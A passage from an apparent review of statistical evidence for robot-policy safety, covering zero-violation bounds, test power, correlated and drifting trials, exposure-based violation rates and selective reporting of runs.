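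The proof by Zuo and colleagues also compares two sources, here with a limit of 0.1 on the average. One source gives 0.05 every time, so it is within the limit. The other gives 0.05 about 89% of the time and 1 otherwise, so its average is 0.15, which is above the limit. Ten samples from the second source have a 33% chance of all being 0.05. Ten identical samples could therefore come from either source, so a valid rule has to add a safety margin to the observed average even when the samples don't vary. Zuo and colleagues show that this margin can't shrink faster than roughly in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as the rule of three.

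Applied to the robot, their argument shows that even a randomized rule can certify a policy that never commits a violation as "below 5%" after 20 trials at most 14% of the time. To do better, the lab needs more than the 20 zeros, such as additional trials, a justified prior or a measurement more detailed than yes or no.

### When the limit is on average cost

Some hardware results are average costs, such as those for SPiDR, which come from five and ten trials per policy. An average cost is harder to bound than a violation rate because one rare trial can have a very high cost.

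Suppose the cost is the number of time steps the arm spends in contact with the box, and the budget is an average of 0.1 steps per trial. A trial lasts 30 seconds at 20 steps a second, so its maximum cost is 600. A policy that jams the arm against the box for the whole of one trial in a thousand, and never touches it in the others, has an average cost of 0.6, six times the budget. But it has a 99% chance of completing ten trials without contact, and a 95% chance of completing fifty.

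After ten trials without contact, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 26% of trials would involve contact. Each of those could have up to 600 steps of contact, so the upper bound on the average is about 155 steps per trial, more than a thousand times the budget of 0.1. To bring the bound down to the budget, the lab would need nearly 18,000 trials without any contact.

GS and colleagues bound averages with Hoeffding's inequality, which also works when some costs are above zero. It adds a margin of (highest possible value − lowest possible value) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the permitted error. With ten trials and a 5% error, the margin is 39% of the range, or 232 steps in this example. The margin depends on the range as well as the number of trials, so a lab that can prove no trial costs more than 20 steps, perhaps because the robot stops itself on contact, gets a margin thirty times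 smaller from the same data.

A standard error doesn't account for a rare high-cost trial that the lab didn't observe. It measures the spread among the observed costs, so it is zero when they are all zero, just as the Wald interval then has zero width.

### The distance to deployment

A robot that carries a hundred bowls a day and hits something once a month has a violation rate of about 1 in 3,000. Showing that the rate is no higher than this would take about 9,000 trials without a violation. Sandhu and colleagues ran 14.8 trials an hour by hand. At that rate, 9,000 trials would take roughly 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks.

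Serious injuries have to be far rarer than bumps, so showing that they are rare enough takes much more testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news report on the study, matching that rate at 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a fatality. This figure follows from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the target rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries. Less serious events require fewer miles. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests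 of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) puts the distance between police-reported crashes at about 530,000 miles, so matching that rate would take 1.6 million miles without such a crash.

Industrial standards use failure rates per hour. The rule of three still applies, so T hours without an event give an upper bound of about 3/T events per hour. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades functions such as an emergency stop by their probability of dangerous failure per hour. At performance level d, which standards for industrial robots have traditionally required, the probability must be below one in a million. To demonstrate that by testing, a machine would have to run for three million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the known failure rates of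 components, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults that the system detects by itself. They can't do this for a learned policy, because a neural network isn't made of components with known failure rates.

Ten one-minute trials without a violation give ten minutes of movement and an upper bound of 18 violations an hour. Comparing this bound with the standard is a little unfair, because the standard covers the stop function and not the behaviour of the robot it stops. Still, the comparison suggests why a lab would rather put a conventional safety system around a learned policy than try to certify the policy by watching it.

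In a 1993 paper, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the limits of testing software for uses such as aircraft control, where the target can be one failure in a billion hours. They showed that if the only evidence is a period of operation without failure, the system has about an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. A century without failure would therefore give about an even chance of another century, which is far short of a billion hours.

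The argument continues. Jones (2025), in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that Kalra and Paddock had fed simplistic assumptions into a basic formula. Strigini (2025), replying there, defended the conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. He also stated the assumption that the system and how people use it stay the same. Robotics labs routinely break this assumption. If a lab fine-tunes the policy after the twentieth trial, the count for the new policy starts again at zero.

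### What ten clean trials do support

Ten clean trials are good evidence that a policy is not badly unsafe under the conditions tested. If the violation rate were 40%, as it was for the baseline policy in the earlier simulated example, the probability of ten clean trials would be 0.6%. An afternoon of testing is therefore useful to a lab worried that its policy would fail badly on real hardware.

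A short run of trials without a violation is weak evidence that a policy is good rather than mediocre. A policy with a 2% violation rate is only 2.3 times as likely to complete ten trials without a violation as one with a 10% rate. A lab whose policy had a 2% rate in simulation can say that ten clean hardware trials are consistent with that rate, but they are also consistent with a rate of 20%.

By Littlewood and Strigini's rule with a uniform prior, after ten clean trials the chance that the next m are all clean is 11/(11 + m). The next trial has a 92% chance of being clean, but the next eleven have only a 50% chance of all being clean.

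The bound also depends on how a lab divides its trials among tasks. *SafeDojo* ran ten trials on each of five tasks. If all fifty had finished without a violation, the bound on the average violation rate across the tasks would have been 5.8%, but the bound for any one task, from its own ten trials, would still have been 26%. The policy could be nearly perfect at four of the tasks and hit the box in 20% of its attempts at the fifth.

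In the bowl and box example, the lab could fairly write: "In ten trials with the box in this range of positions, we saw no contact. Assuming the trials were independent, the violation rate under these conditions is below 26% at 95% confidence."

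## How likely are a few dozen trials to reveal a rare violation or a real difference between policies?

Before running any trials, a lab can calculate how likely its experiment is to detect an effect of a given size. Statisticians call this probability power. It depends on the number of trials and the size of the effect, so a test can have high power to detect a policy that hits the box half the time and almost none to detect one that hits it once in a thousand trials.

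### Seeing a rare violation at least once

If the violation rate is p and the n trials are independent, the probability of seeing at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| True violation rate | 10 trials | 20 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

With 15 trials, the median count in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a lab has a 14% chance of seeing at least one violation if violations occur in 1% of trials. Experimenters usually aim for a power, or chance of detection, of at least 80%, which would take 161 trials at that rate and 1,609 at a rate of 0.1%.

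A lab that runs 20 trials of a policy with a 1% violation rate should expect to see no violations. Seeing one is quite informative, because a policy with a 0.1% rate would produce at least one violation in 20 trials only 2% of the time.

### Ten trials against ten

To claim that safety training made the robot safer, a lab has to compare two counts. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) names Fisher's exact test and Barnard's test as the standard ways to compare success rates. Fisher's test is simple enough to work by hand.

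Suppose the safety-trained policy touches the box in none of its ten trials and the baseline policy touches it in three of its ten. Under the assumption used in Fisher's test, that the training made no difference, the three violations were equally likely to fall in any three of the 20 trials. The first has a 10/20 chance of falling among the baseline's trials, which leaves nine baseline trials out of 19 for the second and eight out of 18 for the third. Multiplying the three fractions gives a probability of 0.105 that all three would fall there by chance.

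A three-to-none split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so we double the one-sided probability to get a two-sided p-value of 0.21. If the two policies were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would turn up about one time in five. The difference is not significant by the usual convention, which requires a p-value below 0.05.

| Baseline violations in 10 trials, against none | Probability that all fall on the baseline | Two-sided p-value |
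|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

With ten trials per policy, the baseline has to hit the box in at least five before the other policy's perfect record counts as a significant improvement under Fisher's test. That test is somewhat conservative with small counts. Barnard's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for zero violations against four, so a lab that chose it in advance would need only four baseline violations.

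Running more trials lowers the baseline violation rate required for a significant difference, but hardly changes the number of violations required. With 20 trials per policy, the baseline still needs five violations, or 25%. With 50, it needs six, or 12%, and six is enough however many trials the lab runs. If the baseline has produced only two or three violations, even a safety-trained policy with none in the same number of trials would not be significantly better.

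In the pancake-flipping test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy collided in 2 of 17 runs and another in none of 23. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.17, so we can't conclude from these runs that the second policy is less likely to collide.

These are the counts a lab has to observe, and it will observe them reliably only if the true rates are more extreme. Take the earlier example in which the baseline policy hits the box in 40% of runs and the safety-trained policy in 2%, and suppose this improvement carries over fully to the physical robot. With ten trials per policy, Fisher's test has only 31% power, so the experiment would probably miss the improvement. For an effect this large, 20 trials per policy are enough to raise the power to 86%.

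Vincent and colleagues recommend bounding each policy's own failure rate as well, because these tests only compare policies. Two policies that both fail often can have the same odds ratio, the measure of difference that goes with such tests, as two that both fail rarely.

### Sample sizes for smaller differences

For two true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the usual estimate of the trials needed per policy is

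n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of trials required.

*Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), reports that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. This table uses the same formula for violation rates.

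| Baseline policy | Safety-trained policy | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 17 |
| 40% | 20% | 82 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 |

The formula is an approximation, and Fisher's test needs somewhat more when the counts are small.

At Sandhu and colleagues' manual pace, showing that training cut the violation rate from 2% to 1% would take about 310 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. The bottom two rows of the table each imply about 70 expected violations across the two policies. A lab needs roughly that many to show that a low violation rate has halved, so the rarer the violations, the more trials it must run. Sequential tests, which let a lab stop early once the answer is clear, need up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

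Published advice on trial counts can be too optimistic. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, warns that ten trials give a margin of about 30 percentage points either way on a success rate near 50%. For differences smaller than ten points, it recommends at least 100 trials per task, which reduces the margin to about ten points. But 100 trials are too few to detect even a ten-point difference reliably. If the true success rates are 60% and 70%, 100 trials per policy give only about a 32% chance of finding a significant difference.

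### Why safety tests use hazardous scenes

A lab can make violations more likely to appear in a small number of trials by choosing scenes in which the baseline policy fails often. The box in the *SafeDojo* hardware test and the obstacles in Hu and colleagues' simulated scenes made baseline failures more frequent. Gao and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues also deliberately built risky situations for SafeVLA.

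Putting an obstacle in the arm's way on every trial greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose that in ordinary use something stands in the arm's way on 2% of carries. On those carries the baseline policy hits it half the time and the safety-trained policy 5% of the time, and neither hits anything otherwise, so their overall violation rates are 1% and 0.1%. By the formula, a lab sampling ordinary carries would need about 1,060 trials per policy to show the difference, while a lab that puts a box in the way every time would need about 15.

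But the 5% is now a rate *per carry with a box in the way*. To turn it into a rate for ordinary use, the lab has to multiply it by how often a box is in the way, and a lab that has never observed the robot's intended workplace doesn't know that frequency. Gao and colleagues describe the general method, importance sampling, which tests failures more often than they would naturally occur and then reweights the results. It works only if somebody has specified how likely each kind of disturbance is.

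The multiplication also leaves out every other way of breaking the rule. During an ordinary carry, the arm might swing wide after a bad grasp and hit a shelf that nobody thought of as an obstacle. Training against boxes on the direct path may do nothing to prevent that, and a test in which every scene has such a box will rarely reveal it. A tenfold reduction in violations in staged scenes therefore doesn't imply a tenfold reduction in ordinary use.

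Hazardous scenes are still the right choice for a small comparison. Twenty ordinary trials of each policy would take nearly three hours in total and probably produce no violations for either, so the lab would learn almost nothing about the effect of the training. The paper just needs to state that its rates describe staged hazards, because a 5% collision rate in those scenes doesn't mean that the robot will hit something on one in twenty ordinary carries.

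### A non-significant difference is not equal safety

Suppose a lab speeds up its robot arm and tests whether this made it more dangerous. The arm hits the box in 1 of 20 trials at the old speed and 3 of 20 at the new speed. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.6, so the lab reports "no significant difference in safety". But the observed violation rate tripled, and 20 trials at each speed are too few to tell whether the change was harmless or serious.

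*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on comparing learning algorithms, notes that a non-significant result may be a false negative, meaning that the test missed a real difference. Gao and colleagues also warn that inconclusive differences don't establish equivalence.

In the ten-trial example, where the safety-trained policy never hit the box and the baseline hit it three times, a standard 95% interval for the difference (the Newcombe–Wilson method) runs from −4 to +60 percentage points. The baseline could be slightly safer than the safety-trained policy, or it could hit the box in an extra 60% of trials. Calling the difference "not significant" means only that this interval includes zero.

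To show that two policies are about equally safe, a lab has to choose a margin in advance and then rule out a larger increase in violations. Suppose both versions of the arm have a true violation rate of 10% and the lab wants to rule out an increase of more than five percentage points. With a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power, it needs about 445 trials per version. Researchers need this kind of test whenever they claim that a change left safety unaffected, and it can easily take more trials than showing an improvement.

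### Why significant results from small experiments are exaggerated

When a small experiment reaches statistical significance, the effect is probably real, but the estimate of its size is probably too high.

Suppose the baseline policy truly hits the box in 30% of trials and the safety-trained policy in 10%, a difference of 20 percentage points. With ten trials each, Fisher's test gives a significant result only if the observed difference is at least 50 points, so every significant result overstates the true difference by a factor of at least two and a half. A lab would get a significant result about 6% of the time, usually with no collisions for the safety-trained policy and five or six for the baseline. It would then report that training had eliminated collisions, when training had reduced them by two thirds.

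If a hundred labs ran this experiment and only the significant results attracted attention, readers would see about six papers, nearly all reporting a reduction of 50 points or more. The papers would seem to confirm one another's estimates of the effect, mostly because smaller differences would not have reached the significance threshold. Larger experiments reduce the problem because smaller differences can reach significance. With 50 trials per policy, a difference of 12 points can be enough. *Power failure*, a 2013 paper by Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, discusses this problem in neuroscience, where it is well known.

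Small samples can also show a difference where none exists. Colas and colleagues plot the results of five training runs for each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms that perform equally well. In the plot, one looks clearly better, and the confidence intervals barely overlap.

### Do published improvements survive a significance test?

The most systematic check is *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which audits claims that a new policy beat the previous best on simulated benchmarks. Gao and colleagues cite it for their statement that many reported improvements lack statistical significance. The most popular benchmark is LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks on which 79 papers reported results in March 2026 alone.

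Most papers publish only each policy's average success rate. That isn't enough to test whether one policy's gain over another is significant, because both usually face the same starting scenes and the result depends on which scenes each one failed. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculate two thresholds for the gain. A gain below the lower threshold can't be significant whatever the pattern of successes and failures, while a gain that reaches the upper one is always significant.

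On a LIBERO suite of 500 episodes where the previous best is 95%, their formulas give a lower threshold of 0.6 percentage points and an upper threshold of 2.2. Where the previous best is 99%, only a perfect score is guaranteed to be significant. The best published scores on the four main suites are between 98.8% and 100%, which leaves almost no room for a provable improvement.

| Benchmark | Claimed records that are provably significant |
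|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The remaining claims may still be true, since a gain can be real but too small to prove from two averages. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 do better partly because fewer papers have reported results on them, which leaves larger gaps between successive records. All the scores measure task success in simulation, where episodes are easy to run. Safety claims on hardware are harder to support because hardware experiments have far fewer trials and violations can be much rarer than task failures.

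*SafeDojo* does not report how many of its failed hardware trials involved contact with the box, so it is unclear whether its policy differs significantly from one rival. If no failed trial involved contact, the SafeDojo policy touched the box in 3 of 50 trials and the rival in 17, with a p-value of 0.0008. If the SafeDojo policy touched it in all 12 of its failed trials and the rival in none of its own, the counts are 15 and 17, with a p-value of about 0.8. The second case is unlikely, but only the unpublished counts can rule it out.

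In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tabulated 13 well-known papers on vision-language-action models and similar policies. They typically used 10 to 20 hardware trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. He calculated that detecting a five-point difference in success rate would take 600 to 1,500 paired trials. He also ran four policies on a real arm, with about 35 trials for most combinations of policy and object. The weakest policy was so much worse that resampling suggested five trials per object would usually have revealed this. The top two policies were indistinguishable on every test.

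Some authors check whether their own results could be due to chance. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) counts the simulated episodes on which two policies had different outcomes. Only the new policy succeeded on 19 of these, and only the old one on 8. A fair coin tossed 27 times would give a split at least that uneven 5.2% of the time, so the gain just misses significance at the 5% level. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) compares two versions of its policy on 10,030 simulated scenarios, finds a gap of 0.51 percentage points, and describes it as within noise.

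The Toyota Research Institute team's hardware tests give a sense of what a careful experiment with 50 trials per condition can detect. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* compared two kinds of policy on five complex tasks that were new to the robot and found a significant difference in success rate on only two. When the team instead scored how many steps of each task the robot completed, the difference was significant on four.

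## Do thirty trials count as thirty?

The bounds and power figures so far assume that trials are independent and that each one tests the policy's caution. Hardware trials rarely meet either condition, so thirty of them can provide only as much evidence as ten, or even three, trials that meet both.

### Trials that share a scene

Ten trials with the box in one position share the same bowl, lighting, camera calibration, gap between the box and the arm's path, and usually the same operator. If the arm clears the box on the first trial, it will probably clear it on the second, so the second trial adds less information than the first.

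Statisticians who survey households have the same problem with people who resemble their neighbours, and they correct for it with a quantity called the design effect. Let m be the number of trials per scene and r the correlation between two outcomes from the same scene. At r = 0, one outcome is no guide to the next, and at r = 1 all the trials in a scene end the same way. If a single outcome has variance v, the sum of m outcomes has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv, while the sum of m independent outcomes has variance mv. The design effect is the ratio of the two:

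1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would provide the same amount of information. If a lab runs ten trials in each of five scenes and r is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 50 trials count as about 14. If no violations occur, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 5.8% to about 20%.

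| 50 clean trials, r = 0.3 | Effective sample size | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 scenes, 1 trial each | 50 | 5.8% |
| 25 scenes, 2 trials each | 38 | 7.5% |
| 10 scenes, 5 trials each | 23 | 12% |
| 5 scenes, 10 trials each | 14 | 20% |
| 1 scene, 50 trials | 3 | 61% |

More trials in the same five scenes would barely help. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of scenes divided by r, which is 17 here, so even 5,000 clean trials would leave the bound above 16%. Moving the box between trials takes a little more time at each reset but improves the evidence far more than adding trials in the same scenes.

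These bounds are approximations, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, and a run of identical outcomes has no variance. The exact bound depends on how the risk differs between scenes. At r = 0.3, the worst case is a policy that never hits the box in some scenes and hits it often in the rest. For five scenes of ten trials each, this also gives a bound of about 20%. If violation rates across scenes follow a beta distribution instead, the bound is about 13%. A lab can't estimate r from a run without violations, so it has to use another source, such as the baseline policy's violations in the same scenes.

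A value of 0.3 is plausible. Fan and colleagues tested one policy on 200 simulated episodes, 20 for each of ten tasks. In 29 episodes the policy finished the task but broke a safety rule, and 24 of those came from just two tasks. This implies a correlation of about 0.47 between episodes of the same task, so the 200 episodes provide about as much evidence about tasks of this kind in general as 20 independent ones would. The correlation between different arrangements of a single task may well be lower.

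### Reliability without independence

Reliability engineers have the same worry when they test the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace the assumption of independence with a model that has two parameters. One is the failure probability, x, and the other is the probability, λ, that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster together, and so do successes. The probability of n clean tests is

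(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

If trials are independent, a policy that hits the box in 20% of them has an 11% chance of completing ten without hitting it. That chance rises to 31% when λ is 0.6 and to 80% when λ is 1. When λ is 1, running more trials leaves the chance at 80%, because every trial has the same outcome as the first.

This extreme case shows why a long clean record can lower an assessor's confidence. An assessor might be weighing two explanations: either the policy has a 1% violation rate and the trials are independent, or it hits the box every time in 20% of possible setups and never in the rest, and the lab tests only one setup. The chance of ten clean trials is 90% under the first explanation and 80% under the second, so the first fits slightly better. From the 23rd clean trial onwards the second fits better, and after a hundred the chances are 37% under the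 first and 80% under the second. Salako and Zhao suggest two ways this could happen with software: the tests may be unrepresentatively easy, or the checking program may miss failures. In a robot lab, the operator may keep putting the box in a convenient place, or the person scoring may be unable to see the contact.

Salako and Zhao find that the usual confidence is fully justified only if the assessor can rule out positive correlation, in which one success makes the next more likely. Negative correlation does not reduce confidence when there are no failures. In their example, where an assessor gives positive correlation a 5% probability, the usual figure is a good approximation while the tests are few, and for longer if the assessor was already confident before testing. With more tests, the usual figure approaches certainty, while the cautious figure, which allows for positive correlation,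 peaks and then falls towards zero. Robot labs run few trials, but repeating them in one scene makes positive correlation very hard to rule out.

Software that may contain no faults is an exception. In their other paper on correlated tests, Salako and Zhao show that clean tests can't undermine confidence in such software, although the confidence levels off below certainty. Someone who starts out 70% sure that the software is faultless, and gives positive correlation a 5% probability, would never get beyond about 93%. They apply this result to a simple reactor protection system but not to self-driving software, which they say nobody can expect to be faultless because it relies on machine learning. Nobody can expect a learned robot policy to be faultless either, for the same reason.

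### Results that drift between sessions

Conditions in a lab also change from week to week, even when nobody means to change them. *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes an unusually large test of this at Google. Two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months, with the same software and trained model throughout. Bose and Kuang compared the success rate in earlier periods with a baseline from the last two weeks.

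If nothing had changed, nearly all the 95% confidence intervals for the difference should have included zero, but only one did. Somebody looking at the results in order would have concluded that the model in weeks 13 and 14 was the best and the one in weeks 9 and 10 the worst, though they were the same model. Bose and Kuang mention that results can shift this way because people bump the robots, parts wear, the light changes, and the battery's charge affects motor torque. They point out that more trials would not have removed the differences, but would only have narrowed the intervals and made the drift more obvious.

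They then assigned the same trials at random to the same number of groups, and the false differences disappeared. This was inevitable because each random group mixed good and bad weeks, but it shows the benefit of running both policies over the same period and choosing at random which goes next. If a lab instead tests the baseline policy in March and the safety-trained policy in May, a change in the lab can look like an effect of training. Some changes have much larger effects than ordinary wear. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy, for example, stopped succeeding after the lab was reorganised.

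Random assignment helps keep a comparison between two policies fair, but it doesn't make either policy's own rate more general. Bose and Kuang consider the absolute success rate less informative than the difference between policies, because the absolute rate depends to an unknown degree on conditions at the time. An upper bound on a violation rate has the same weakness, since fifty trials without a violation in one afternoon are evidence about the rate under that afternoon's lighting, calibration and battery conditions.

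### Trials in which nothing could go wrong

If the arm drops the bowl before reaching the box, the trial is recorded as clean even though it contained no exposure. An exposure is an occasion when the hazard is present and the policy could commit the violation.

A lab might report 40 trials without a violation when its videos show the arm carrying the bowl past the box in only 12 of them. Those 12 exposures give an upper bound of 22% on the violation rate per exposure. All 40 trials give a bound of 7% on the rate per trial, but that bound is valid only if the arm passes the box equally rarely in future. If the 12 exposures also came from three scenes, with four in each, and the correlation r within a scene is 0.3, they count as about six, and the bound per exposure rises to 38%.

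*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in a simulated benchmark of 200 household tasks. A run counts as "engaged" once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task, and as "vacuous-safe" if the arm never does. Three vision-language-action models with no training on these tasks followed the safety rules in 78% to 83% of runs but completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. The arm never touched a relevant object in half to four-fifths of their safe runs.

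Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule. The violation rate per run is the share of engaged runs multiplied by the violation rate among engaged runs. Fine-tuning raised one of these factors and lowered the other.

| Policy | Engaged runs | Violations per engaged run | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, before training | 41% | 54% | 22% |
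| π0.5, after training | 84% | 21% | 18% |
| π0, before training | 56% | 30% | 17% |
| π0, after training | 96% | 25% | 24% |
| SmolVLA, before training | 33% | 51% | 17% |
| SmolVLA, after training | 89% | 42% | 37% |

After training, all three policies were safer when they engaged with the task, but two committed more violations per run because they engaged much more often. A lab that counted only violations per run would conclude that training had made these two more dangerous. The rate per run is needed to estimate how often a robot in use will break something, but judging whether the policy learned caution requires the rate per exposure.

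Touching a relevant object is still only a rough sign of exposure, since an arm can grasp the bowl and drop it without going near the box. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeStage* that a policy may have a low violation rate because it rarely acts or because it fails before the dangerous part of the task. For hazards present at the start, such as a bottle resting on the can the robot has to move, they identify when moving the can could first make the bottle fall. Approaching or grasping the can doesn't count unless it already disturbs the bottle. A lab could define exposure to the box similarly, for instance as the bowl coming within ten centimetres of it.

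*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts events instead of runs. Grasping an object, for example, triggers a rule that the robot must hold it steadily until release. The paper divides violations by triggered events, so a policy that triggers more events isn't penalized for having more chances to break a rule. Failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per event as successful ones. The contact counts missing from *SafeDojo*'s failed hardware trials therefore matter more, because those trials may well have been the riskier ones.

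Events in the same run are not independent, so a lab that records 200 clean grasps in 20 trials can't use 200 as the sample size in the zero-violation formula. Under the rule against spreading contamination from raw food, one triggering event can also lead to several violations. The policies averaged between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per event, so some of the ratios aren't probabilities.

Inactivity is not always a problem. Fan and colleagues checked 22,500 simulated runs, across 81 combinations of policy and task set, for runs in which the robot never touched anything. Seventy combinations had no such runs, and in the worst, they made up 7.2% of runs. Excluding them changed no safety rate by more than 3.8 percentage points. Once the contact data exist, the check takes only a few lines of code, and it removes the obvious objection that inactivity distorted the safety rates.

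Fan and colleagues also counted by exposure on hardware, in a pilot with SmolVLA on a low-cost SO-101 arm. The robot tried ten times to pick up each of four grocery items and place it in a box. One rule forbade letting the item slip or fall before the intended release, and they applied it only to the 28 trials in which the robot lifted the item. The robot broke the rule in 6 of them, or 21%. Dividing by all 40 trials would have given 15%. The robot lifted the fruit punch in only five of ten trials and never dropped it, so the upper bound on its drop rate for that item is 45%. Ten lifts without a drop would have lowered the bound to 26%.

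Peng and colleagues' tables of hardware results list successes and violations but not whether the policy engaged with the task, so one result is hard to interpret. In a drawer-opening task, a policy based on GR00T N1.6 violated the rules in 21 of 30 trials. When the team changed the target's appearance or moved the objects, it violated them in only 4 of 30. The policy may have acted more safely in the altered scenes, or it may have stopped reaching the objects.

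### A bound covers only the conditions sampled

In another hardware task, a robot arm had to take an object out of crowded tableware without dropping it or knocking anything over. Peng and colleagues ran two policies, based on π0.5 and π0, for 30 trials each in one fixed scene, and neither committed a violation. That gives each policy an upper bound of 9.5% on its violation rate. They then ran 15 trials per policy with the target in a different colour and 15 with the objects in different places. The π0.5 policy committed violations in 17 of its 30 new trials, and the π0 policy in 20 of its 30.

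The 9.5% bound was valid for the original scene, apart from any drift, but it did not apply to the altered ones. If r is 0.3, thirty trials in a single scene count as only about three when the bound is meant to cover scenes in general, and the bound becomes 62%. That is close to the observed rates of 57% and 67%, but partly by luck, since 0.3 is an assumed value and the team chose the alterations to be unfamiliar to the policies. Neither policy committed a violation in 30 simulated runs with the same kinds of alteration, so simulation did not predict the violations. Across the twelve settings that the team tested both in simulation and on hardware, the correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for success rates and 0.09 for violation rates. The physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and an operator scored the physical trials by eye.

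Each run of a training method also produces a different policy, so a result for one policy is not a result for the method. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 three times to prefer safe runs to unsafe ones and tested each version on the same 200 simulated episodes. The original policy had finished the task unsafely in 29 of them, and the three new versions did so in 11, 16 and 22. A researcher who trained only one version could therefore have reported a reduction in unsafe successes as large as 62% or as small as 24%. Part of that spread is sampling error, but more trials of one version could not show how the others behave.

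For a claim about a training method, each trained policy is in effect a single trial. Even if all five policies that As and colleagues trained with their method had passed a safety test, the method might still produce a failing policy up to 45% of the time.

Trials in one lab sample only one environment. Salako and Zhao require each test case to be as likely in testing as in use, which a lab can't arrange for a household robot without data from people's homes. The surroundings alone can matter. In one simulated test, Peng and colleagues moved the same tabletop setup into different rooms. The fine-tuned π0 policy's violation rate among engaged runs rose from 48% to 68% on stacking tasks but fell from 40% to 27% on tasks with jars. A lab therefore can't assume that violations will be more common in a home than in its own tests.

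## How does choosing which runs to report change the evidence?

Every bound so far assumes that the lab published all the trials it ran. If a lab runs 30 trials and publishes the best 10, the arithmetic for 10 trials no longer applies, even though each published trial is real. This can happen without dishonesty, because somebody has to decide when debugging ends and testing begins, which version of the policy to test, and whether a trial with a loose gripper counts, and people often make these decisions after seeing what the robot did.

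### Filming until a run is clean

A policy that hits the box in half of its trials has a 97% chance of at least one clean run in five attempts. A policy that hits it nine times out of ten needs ten attempts on average to produce a clean run, or about 40 minutes at the manual pace that Sandhu and colleagues reported. A clean video therefore rules out almost no collision rate. Even if the lab films one trial and commits to publishing it whatever happens, a clean result only gives an upper bound of 95% on the collision rate.

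Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris (2020), in *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos*, took their bad examples from videos that they or their collaborators had made. One is a single continuous shot of a person stacking cups with a remotely controlled robot, with no indication of how many attempts came before it. In another, a robot bakes cookies, filmed from many camera angles, and viewers can't tell whether they are watching one trial or several. In their checklist, they ask researchers to keep every recording and upload them all if possible, to pick out the failures, and to state how many trials it took to get the successful one. They also ask researchers to mark splices between trials, display the playback speed, and point out any supporting equipment, such as motion-capture cameras that give the robot the objects' positions.

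The roboticist Ludovic Righetti says in NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot* that scientific papers always require uncut footage. This prevents splicing, but researchers could still film several attempts and show only the best one.

Researchers can reply that a demonstration video is meant only to show that something is possible. Rosen and colleagues quote the roboticist Nick Roy, who says the essence of robot research is to make a robot do something new and explain why it works. The discarded takes don't matter for that purpose.

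The reply doesn't apply to safety claims, which are about how rarely something happens. For example, Hu and colleagues leave the physical results for AEGIS to a video, which can't show how often the filter fails.

### Repeating the session, or stopping at a good moment

A policy that violates in 10% of trials has a 35% chance of completing a ten-trial session with no violations. If the lab runs three sessions, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − (1 − 0.35)³, or 72%. A paper that reports only the clean session will give an upper bound of 26% on the violation rate, the same as if the lab had run only those ten trials.

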